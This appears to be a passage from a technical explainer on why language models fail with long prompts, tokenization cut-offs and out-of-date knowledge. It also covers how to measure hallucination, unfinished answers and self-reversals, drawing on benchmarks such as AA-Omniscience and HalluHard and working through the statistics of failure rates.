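A model can also find the right passage in a long prompt and still answer wrongly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000-token prompts, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24 percent.

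Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. In one example, 25,000 spaces separated the statements $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$ from the question. The model wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, then said it did not have the value of $x_2$ and could not answer. Without the spaces, it answered 146. A very long prompt can produce a contradiction that looks like a failure of reasoning.

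Two further experiments help to explain why:

- Du and colleagues blocked attention to the filler, so the model could use only the facts and the question, though these were still 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three given numbers fell from 97 to 47 percent, and at writing short programs from 57 to 7 percent.
- They put the blank space first, with the facts directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B.

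The paper concludes that length alone is harmful, but the experiments seem to involve two different effects. Blocking the filler leaves distance as the only change, which suggests poor handling of long distances. With the facts beside the question, the distances between them are short, but the model can attend to thousands of blanks. Suppose that a relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than each blank's. Among 100 blanks it gets

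$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 100} \approx 99.5\%$$

of the attention, but among 30,000 it gets only 42 percent. The numbers are made up, and the experiment doesn't establish that this dilution caused the errors.

The larger closed models of the time did much better with blank space. GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly at every length, but its score on school mathematics fell 7 points at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0's rose 6. The published figures for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, so they probably contain a mistake.

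Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant facts from the long prompt, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new, short prompt. This remedy raised its accuracy on school mathematics at 26,250 tokens from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, but it depends on the model finding the right facts.

### A trade-off inside the rotations

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) offers a theory of why rotary models get worse within their supported range. Fast-rotating pairs of dimensions help a head distinguish neighbouring positions, but they also make its relative scoring of two tokens fluctuate with distance. Slow-rotating pairs keep that scoring steady but barely respond to a shift of one token.

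Suppose a query about a country should prefer the key "France" to the key "chair", and that the difference between their scores at distance $m$ is

$$D(m) = 1 + 1.5\cos m$$

The constant comes from slow pairs and the cosine from the fastest one. "France" scores 2.5 higher than "chair" at distance 0 but about 0.5 lower at distance 3. Over a long text, "chair" scores higher at about 27 percent of distances. Reducing the cosine's coefficient from 1.5 to 0.5 would prevent these reversals, but it would also cut the head's response to a one-token shift to a third. Longer texts make this trade-off harder because more pairs complete at least one full turn. With the base of 10,000 used earlier, 46 of the 64 pairs complete one over 4,096 tokens and 60 over 32,768.

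Wu and colleagues measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 task settings. Reversed preferences affected reasoning tasks more than other tasks, and blurred positions affected retrieval tasks with several keys more than other tasks. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs to suit the task improved results in about two-thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These are the best results from several strengths tried on the same examples, so the gains on new prompts would probably be smaller.

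However, the number of items in a prompt can matter more than its length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) asked models to process many items in one prompt. Padding each item until the prompt was more than twice as long left success rates broadly similar, while adding more items lowered them. A test of length therefore has to keep the number of items fixed.

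### Longer documents and invented details

A longer prompt can also lead to more hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents, including some about people or things the documents never mentioned. Lengthening the prompt from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invented answers to such questions from 42 to 54 percent, and GLM 4.5 Air's from 3 to 12 percent. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 models, although one model showed no decline.

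*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Each score in the table is an average over a range of prompt lengths, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.7 without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 |

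The overall scores understate the decline because one of their three parts comes from fixed-length tests. On a hard retrieval test with eight hidden targets, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50, so its average beyond 128,000 tokens must have been about 45. Yet it scored 98 over the full range at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt. Evidently, how well a model learns from a million tokens of examples is a poor guide to how well it can find particular passages among them.

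The testers cut out the middle of any prompt that was too long for a model's context window, so some of the weakest results at long lengths reflect missing text. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30 at 128,000 tokens to 7 at 256,000, which looks more like the result of exceeding the window than a gradual decline. Reasoning models generally declined less, but they also differ in training and in how much they write. Huang and colleagues published these results in May 2026, and newer flagship models may do better.

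### Noise and scrambled text

Inputs can also be unfamiliar in content. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations to find the features that the noise triggered, then looked for real photographs that activated the same features. Many of the features responded to a single recognizable kind of object. Adding some of these features to the activations for unrelated photographs made CLIP label all 32 test images as the corresponding object. So the features had their usual effect on CLIP's labels, even though they were found using noise that contained no objects.

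Suresh and colleagues ran the corresponding test on text, using shuffled words instead of noise. Pythia-160M, a small language model, activated up to 81 more features on average on the shuffled passages than on the originals. Shuffling blocks of 30 words had a much smaller effect. The extra features may represent meaning that wasn't in the text, or the autoencoders, which were trained only on normal text, may have needed more features to describe unfamiliar activations.

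A third experiment used ordinary articles. Suresh and colleagues could predict with 73 percent accuracy whether Gemma 2B's summary of an article would score above or below the median for hallucination, based on the features active while the model read the article. Switching off ten features lowered the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, where 1 is the worst possible. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because the summaries were selected for their high scores. All three models are small, and none of the experiments shows that garbled input causes a current chatbot to invent facts. Still, they give reason to check a scanned document for garbled text before concluding that the model lacks knowledge.

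### Invented names and events after the cutoff

A fluent question can contain a name that never appears in the training data. The model may abstain, helped by the familiar-name features discussed earlier, or it may treat the name as another example of a known type, as models usually did with the nonexistent JavaScript packages.

Events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, cause a different problem. If a town elected a new mayor after the cutoff, a model asked who the mayor is may name the previous one, because that person was still in office when the training text ended. It would probably give the same name every time, so resampling would not reveal the error. The training text also contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years.

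An investigator can test for this by adding a date to the question. If the model correctly names the mayor for a date before the cutoff and gives the same name for today, its knowledge is probably out of date. Supplying a recent document is then the right remedy.

A model may also abstain because of a superficial cue such as a recent year, as Qwen seemed to do. To test for this, the investigator can invent two festivals, one set in 1987 and one set after the model's training cutoff, and ask who won the top prize at each. A model that names a winner for the first but abstains on the second is responding to the date, since neither festival exists.

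### Text after the end of an answer

If the serving software doesn't recognize an end token, it adds the token to the text and has the model generate another. The model then predicts what tends to follow a finished answer, which in a chat is often another message from the user. It may write that message, answer it, and keep writing both sides of the conversation.

If the app hides the markers between turns, a model that keeps writing past the end of its turn can appear to reverse itself. Suppose the model correctly gives 1932 as a bridge's opening year, ends its turn, and then writes "Are you sure?" as the imagined user. It might then apologize and change the year to 1934. The reader sees one answer that contradicts itself, but the raw output has an end token after the correct year. Adding that token to the list of stopping tokens fixes the problem.

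Researchers sometimes produce imagined user turns on purpose. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) places the user-message marker after the assistant's answer and lets the model continue, to see whether the new message responds to the answer. An investigator who has forced a model past its end token should also distinguish any imagined user turn from the assistant's answer. That turn predicts what a user might write, so it is poor evidence that the model was unsure of its answer.

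### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt can be unfamiliar to the model even if it looks ordinary to the person who wrote it. For example, many models represent the last three characters of the Python line `def main():` as a single token, `():`. If a prompt ends after `def main()`, the model receives a different token, `()`. In training, no colon followed that token, because the parentheses and colon would have formed the longer token. The model therefore gives the colon a very low probability, although any programmer would write it next.

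English prompts usually avoid this problem if they end with a complete word and no trailing space. In an artificial example of the problem, a small Llama model gives "processing" a probability of 79 percent after "natural language", but gives the missing "g" only 0.2 percent after "natural language processin".

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often natural prompts are at risk. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the model. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every model tested except Gemma.

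They then asked models to repeat a sentence or program and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy when that beginning ended partway through a token and when they shortened it to end at the previous token boundary.

| Material | Ends inside a token | Ends at a token boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15% | 94% |
| German | 16% | 89% |
| Code | 5% | 88% |

Accuracy fell by 61 to 96 points across all the models. Missing knowledge can't explain the loss, because the models only had to copy text that was already in the prompt. Larger models did no better, perhaps because they had learned the usual token boundaries more thoroughly. A common fix, token healing, removes the last token and makes the model begin its output with the removed characters. It raised Qwen's accuracy to between 83 and 99 percent. ByteSampler, which considers every valid way of splitting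 the end of the prompt into tokens, reached 100 percent on all three kinds of material, with about one extra step of computation per prompt.

Chat users rarely encounter this fault, because special tokens separate their message from the answer. It can easily affect code completion and the tests described earlier, in which an investigator edits an answer and lets the model continue. If the edited text doesn't end at a token boundary, the cut itself may cause the next error.

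### Varying one thing at a time

Suppose a developer gives a model 90,000 tokens of county records and asks when a bridge opened. The records say 1932, but the model answers 1934. Before running any comparisons, the developer should confirm that the relevant passage reached the model, since some apps cut long documents without notice. The next steps are:

1. Ask the question with only the relevant passage. If the answer is still wrong, length isn't the cause.
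2. Change the total length while keeping the passage the same distance from the question.
3. Keep the total length fixed and move the passage.
4. Keep the length and the position fixed, and replace the bridge's name with an invented one of about the same number of tokens.

The filler should be similar material in every version, without any other bridge's opening date. Fifty fresh conversations per version might give these made-up results:

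| Total length | Distance from passage to question | Bridge's name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | Next to it | Real | 49 of 50 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 tokens | Real | 41 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 tokens | Real | 38 |
| 90,000 | 45,000 tokens | Real | 21 |
| 90,000 | 45,000 tokens | Invented | 23 |

Lengthening the input from 20,000 to 90,000 tokens makes little difference if the passage stays at the same distance. Moving the passage farther away lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so its position matters most. The invented name has no clear effect.

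In the last two versions, the passage was also in the middle of the records. Models tend to retrieve information from the middle of a long text less accurately than from either end, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts. The developer can try putting the passage at the start, 90,000 tokens from the question. If accuracy improves, distance alone can't explain the errors. With an open model, the developer can also shift the distances as An and colleagues did. An improvement would suggest that the model had too little training on the original distances.

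Changing the date in the records to 1957 tests whether the model is using them at all. If it still answers 1934, it is probably relying on something it learned in training. If it quotes the passage correctly but gives the wrong year, the most promising fix is to copy the quoted passage into a new, short prompt. The developer should also record the length of the answers, because a model that estimates it is near its context limit may end its answer early even if it has found the right passage.

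## Measuring how often answers are false, reversed or unfinished

To compare two models or learn whether a fix worked, a developer needs a failure rate, which is the number of bad answers divided by the number of chances to give one. Testers use different denominators, so the same set of answers can give rates that differ by a factor of three.

### Three rates from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. The current version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* sorts replies into correct ($C$), wrong ($W$), partial ($P$) and not attempted ($N$), and reports three figures:

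$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+W+P+N}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C-W}{C+W+P+N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+N}$$

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent, the highest on the page, and a net score of 46. The difference between them is the share of wrong answers, 22 percent. The other 10 percent were partial or not attempted, so the hallucination rate is

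$$\frac{22}{22+10} \approx 69\%$$

Because the published scores are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 65 to 73 percent. The rate covers only the 32 questions in every hundred that Fable 5.1 doesn't get right. On those, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If its accuracy is $a$ percent, then

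$$a - 0.11\,(100-a) = 54$$

so $a$ is about 59, and about 5 percent of its answers were wrong.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 5% |
| Replies that were either right or wrong | 24% | 7% |
| Replies that were not correct (the published rate) | 69% | 11% |

For someone who already has an answer, the middle row gives the chance that it is wrong. The last row shows how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know.

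The published rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 learned the answers to five on which it now abstains, and nothing else changed. It would give 73 correct answers and the same 22 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69 to 81 percent.

A low hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the current list, 4 percent. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46, and its accuracy was therefore at most about 48 percent. On an earlier Artificial Analysis list, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has a billion parameters, judging by its name. A model that small can't know many obscure facts, so it must have abstained on nearly everything.

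People who write about the test sometimes get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a rate of 88 percent. These add up to 142 percent, so they can't both be shares of the same total. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is 46 out of every 100. The model gave wrong answers to 88 percent of those, or about 40. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to its reported net score of 13. The same calculation can be used to check any report that gives all three figures.

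The newest models still hallucinate. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. The announcement's text gives no hallucination rate for Fable 5.2, and the rate can't be inferred from the model's accuracy.

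Net scores have risen a great deal, though. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was just above zero. A year later the best was 54, on a set of questions that left out the easiest ones.

### When a rate changes but the model does not

The hallucination rate can exaggerate small differences between accurate models. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 63.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6 percent for Fable 5.1, with accuracies of 65.4 and 67.2 percent. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives 22.0 and 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions. The nine-point rise therefore corresponds to fewer than two more wrong answers per hundred. Fable 5.1 also gave nearly two more right answers per hundred, so the net scores were level.

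The same model can also get different scores at different times. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55 percent and a net score of 40 for Fable 5. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 61 percent, four points below September's figure. A change in the grader, the questions, the settings or the served model could have caused the difference. Comparing June's figure for Fable 5 with September's for Fable 5.1 would show a rise of almost 18 points, twice the difference between the two models when tested together.

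Some scores published for one model also include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Anthropic's safeguards passed some of Fable 5's questions to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests including AA-Omniscience.

There is little sign so far that developers have trained on the questions Artificial Analysis has made public, which would make their models look more reliable than they are. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

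### Counting claims instead of questions

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measured hallucination in long answers, such as a page of legal advice, which may contain thirty claims to grade instead of one. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

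For the three subjects with citations, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model and drew up to five claims at random from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim failed, although the reference was correct, because the paper states that the answers should not change over time.

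Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader looked for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. It counted the whole answer as a hallucination if even one function was invented.

| Hallucination rate, percent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
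| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These models date from late 2025 and have several successors, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The effect of web search is more likely to last. Search halved Opus 4.5's average, almost entirely because of decreases in research and medicine. The small increases for Opus in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law could be due to chance.

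The average combines two kinds of rate. The first three rows are shares of claims and the programming row is a share of answers. If a program makes five calls to outside functions and each has a 5.8 percent chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invention is

$$1 - (1-0.058)^5 \approx 26\%$$

Opus 4.5's 25.7 percent in programming could therefore correspond to an error rate of about 6 percent per call, which is much further below its 84 percent in research than the table suggests.

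The percentage of claims that are false also hides changes in how much a model writes. On legal questions, Opus 4.5's rate of false claims fell slightly, from 46.2 percent at low reasoning effort to 44.8 percent at high effort, while the number of false claims in the sample rose from about 547 to about 651. The number rose because the high-effort answers contained more claims to extract, which increased the sample from 1,184 claims to 1,454.

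Hallucination rates rose in the later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later. The share ranged from 4 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning model and Opus 4.5 to 20 percent (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Most false references didn't reappear, so copying them can explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also be about more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, and the researchers noted that those conversations tended to narrow to one function or bug.

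### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent on the original AA-Omniscience and 62 percent on HalluHard. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 88 percent is a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to about 40 percent of all AA-Omniscience questions, a more comparable figure that is lower than its HalluHard rate.

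HalluHard is also stricter about what counts as true. A correct statement fails if its citation is wrong or its source only partly supports it. A model that states the law correctly but cites the wrong page number would do better on AA-Omniscience.

The two tests also treat abstention differently. On AA-Omniscience, a model can lower its hallucination rate by answering "I don't know". HalluHard prompts models for a long answer with citations, and its grader skips expressions of uncertainty. A model that omits a doubtful detail therefore removes one claim from the total but still has to support the rest. Opus 4.5 abstained on far more SimpleQA questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but their average hallucination rates on HalluHard without web search were similar, at 60 and 62 percent respectively.

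The measured rate also depends on which questions are asked. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about obscure real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the real ones, so a tester could lower most models' rates by including more invented items. Likewise, GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29 percent of answers about Python but 63 percent of those about Scala, a less common language. HalluHard gives its four programming languages equal weight, but a company that writes only Python would want the rate for Python alone.

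Both tests deliberately use difficult questions, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary chat contains a false statement. The figures are better for comparing models on similar work. A lawyer who wants cited cases would learn more from HalluHard's legal results than from either average.

### Errors made by the grader

People can't read thousands of sources for every new model, so a language model usually does the grading. HalluHard uses GPT-5-mini, which searches the web up to five times per claim, opens the sources, including PDFs, and decides whether they support the claim.

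To check the grader, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The grader matched their joint verdict 87.9 percent of the time, and an older grader that reads only search-result snippets matched it 81.8 percent of the time.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors make its figure too high or too low. If all the disagreements went one way, the figure would be off by 12 points, and human graders could put the 29.6 percent for Opus 4.5 with web search on research questions anywhere from about 18 to 42 percent. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. HalluHard's rules can both raise and lower the figure, since a claim fails if its citation is too vague to identify one source but passes if the grader can't open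 the page.

The effect on a rate depends on how common false claims are. Let $r$ be the true share of false claims, $s$ the share of false claims that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a grader flags 90 percent of wrong answers ($s$) and 10 percent of correct ones ($f$). If a model's true error rate is 30 percent, the measured rate is 34 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. If a much better model's true rate is 5 percent, the measured rate is 14 percent, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are actually correct. A grader that was accurate enough for last year's models may therefore be too inaccurate for better ones.

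The grader, GPT-5-mini, may also favour other OpenAI models, because it could mark as true a misconception that they all learned from similar training data. Fan and colleagues checked the grader on too few claims to rule this out, so a difference of two or three points between companies' models on this benchmark means little.

### Counting unfinished answers

Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions under an output cap. It gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and the cap cuts off the other 25. Its accuracy is 60 percent of all questions but

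$$\frac{60}{60+15} = 80\%$$

of the answers it finished. If it could finish the rest, its accuracy would end up between 60 and 85 percent. Assuming 80 percent would probably be too optimistic, because answers that take longest are often to the hardest questions.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, November 2026) adapts a method from medical statistics to this problem. Patients in survival studies often die of different causes, such as cancer or heart disease, and some are still alive when the study ends. Statisticians call the different causes of death competing risks and the cases of surviving patients censored. The paper measures time in output tokens, treats correct and incorrect answers as the competing risks, and counts answers still unfinished at the output cap as censored.

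In one example, Qwen3-8B had to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. It got the right answer in one attempt after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made a division error, rejected 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. Marking the third attempt wrong would treat it like the second, although nobody knows how it would have ended.

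The calculation divides the token count into intervals. For each interval $j$ and outcome $k$, it takes the share of answers still running at the start that finish with that outcome:

$$h_k(j) = \frac{\text{answers that finish in interval } j \text{ with outcome } k}{\text{answers still running at its start}}$$

If $S(j-1)$ is the share still running when interval $j$ begins, the probability of having finished with outcome $k$ by the end of interval $t$ is

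$$F_k(t) = \sum_{j \le t} S(j-1)\,h_k(j)$$

Jiang and colleagues also give a version for continuous time and fit a model that predicts these probabilities from the wording of the question. The simple version is enough for a table. With made-up timings, the 100 mathematics answers might develop like this:

| Tokens used | Correct | Wrong | Still running | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
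| 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 55 | 11 | 34 | 83% |
| 4,096 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |

Lowering the cap from 4,096 to 1,000 tokens would raise accuracy among finished answers from 80 to 89 percent, but the model would solve a third fewer problems. Reporting all three shares at each cap keeps readers from mistaking the higher accuracy for an improvement.

If every answer had the same cap, plain counting would give the same shares. The method is useful when caps differ, because an answer that one app cut off at 1,000 tokens still counts in the first interval and drops out after it. Treating wrong answers as if they had only been cut off would be a mistake, because it assumes that some of them could still have come out right. In the example, it would put the probability of a correct answer within 4,096 tokens at 63 percent instead of 60.

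Jiang and colleagues used their fitted model to choose a language model and a cap for each question in advance. In a test of ten model configurations on school-competition mathematics, this cut the average cost by 53 percent compared with a strong alternative, under hypothetical prices. Accuracy was 96.4 percent, compared with 97.3 percent for the alternative.

Their categories don't cover every kind of incomplete answer. If a model selects the end token after six of ten requested items, the method treats the answer as finished and would count it as wrong. Someone who wants to know how often answers stop early should record that as a separate outcome, using the stop reason to distinguish these answers from ones that reached the cap. Repetition loops also need their own label, because the method assumes that an answer still running at the cap could have finished later, and a locked loop would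 never finish.

### Counting reversals

No standard benchmark counts how often models reverse themselves. Merzouk and colleagues counted the word "Wait", which includes checks that changed nothing. Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct results in each answer and found more than one in at most 16 percent of their reasoning models' answers. McKenzie and colleagues counted restarts in answers that they were steering off topic. None of these is an estimate of how often users of an ordinary chatbot see an answer contradict itself.

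A reversal can be defined as an assertion that contradicts an earlier one in the same answer. Changing a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1934 is a reversal, but narrowing it from 1932 to May 1932 only adds detail. Suppositions don't count as assertions, so a proof that begins "suppose the number is prime" and ends in a contradiction contains no reversal. The definition doesn't depend on retraction words such as "Wait", because an answer can change a date without using one, or use one and then confirm the date.

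To apply it, a grader lists every statement of the answer to the user's question, in order, and compares each with the one before. The grader then marks the first and last versions as right or wrong. For 200 questions, the result might be:

| First version | Last version | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 144 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 5 |
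| Wrong | The same | 25 |

The table shows 31 reversals in 200 answers, or 15.5 percent. This overall rate is less useful than the rates at which the model corrected answers that began wrong (20 of 50, or 40 percent) and reversed answers that began right into wrong ones (6 of 150, or 4 percent).

Those two rates are a better measure of how the model revises its answers than the share of reversals that ended in a right answer, which was 20 of 31 here. Suppose a newer model gets 190 first versions right, and corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates. It would correct 4 answers and spoil about 8, so most of its reversals would do harm even though it is no worse at checking its work.

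Comparing only the first and last versions misses answers that go back and forth, like the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 alternated between 24 and 48, so the number of changes should be recorded separately. Unfinished answers should have their own row rather than be counted as answers without a reversal, because the cap may have cut off a correction.

Reasoning models often reverse themselves in their hidden reasoning, so graders should count those reversals separately from reversals in the visible answer. They should also keep a separate count of reversals that come after the user asks "Are you sure?", since the user's doubt may have caused them.

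Two people should label some of the answers independently. Because reversals are uncommon, overall agreement can be misleading. If each person marks 10 of 200 answers as reversals, but only 5 are the same, they agree on 190 answers, or 95 percent. Yet they agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked, which suggests that the definition of a reversal needs more work.

### A minimal measurement plan

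A developer who wants rates for a product can get useful ones from about 600 answers:

1. Write down the categories before reading any answers: correct, wrong, abstained, stopped early and cut off, with a separate mark for reversals.
2. Draw 400 questions at random from real use, and get one answer to each with the product's normal settings.
3. Pick 50 of those questions at random and get four more answers to each, in fresh conversations.
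4. Save the stop reason, token counts, model name and date with every answer.
5. Have a language model grade the answers, then check by hand 100 that it passed and 100 that it marked wrong, or all of them if there are fewer.
6. Report the counts in every category, with a confidence interval for each rate.

The sample size follows from the precision needed. If $n$ independent answers have a failure rate of $p$, the 95 percent interval extends about

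$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. With 400 answers and a rate near 50 percent, that is 4.9 percentage points. With only the 100 mathematics answers above, the accuracy of 60 percent would have a margin of almost 10 points. The formula fails when failures are very rare. If none of $n$ answers fails, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so 400 answers without a single empty reply rule out only rates above 0.75 percent.

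More questions usually improve a rate more than repeats do, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. With $k$ answers to each question and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ answers are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five answers to each of 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 147. The same applies to claims from one conversation. HalluHard's 1,500 claims come from 100 conversations, about 15 in each. If their correlation were only 0.1, the margin on Opus 4.5's legal rate would be 3.9 points instead of the 2.5 that the formula for independent claims gives.

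Repeating each question shows whether failures are spread across all questions or concentrated in a few. A failure rate of 10 percent could mean that every question fails one time in ten, or that one question in ten always fails. Asking again helps only in the first case.

A simple way to compute the interval is to find the rate for each question, draw 400 questions at random with replacement from the original 400, average their rates, and repeat the draw a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of these averages is the interval. The method accounts for correlation between answers to the same question because it draws them together.

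The checks by hand can correct the grader's figure. Suppose the grader marks 20 percent of answers wrong, 90 of the 100 checked from that group really are wrong, and so are 4 of the 100 checked from the answers it passed. The corrected rate is

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.04 \approx 21\%$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they may not for another model, so each model needs its own checks.

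To compare two models, the developer should give both the same questions and count the questions that only one of them fails. Suppose model A fails on 80 of 400 questions and model B on 60, with 40 failures in common. A fails alone on 40 questions and B on 20. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, so B is probably better. With a separate set of 400 questions for each model, the same failure rates would give a margin of 5.3 points, too wide to tell the models apart.
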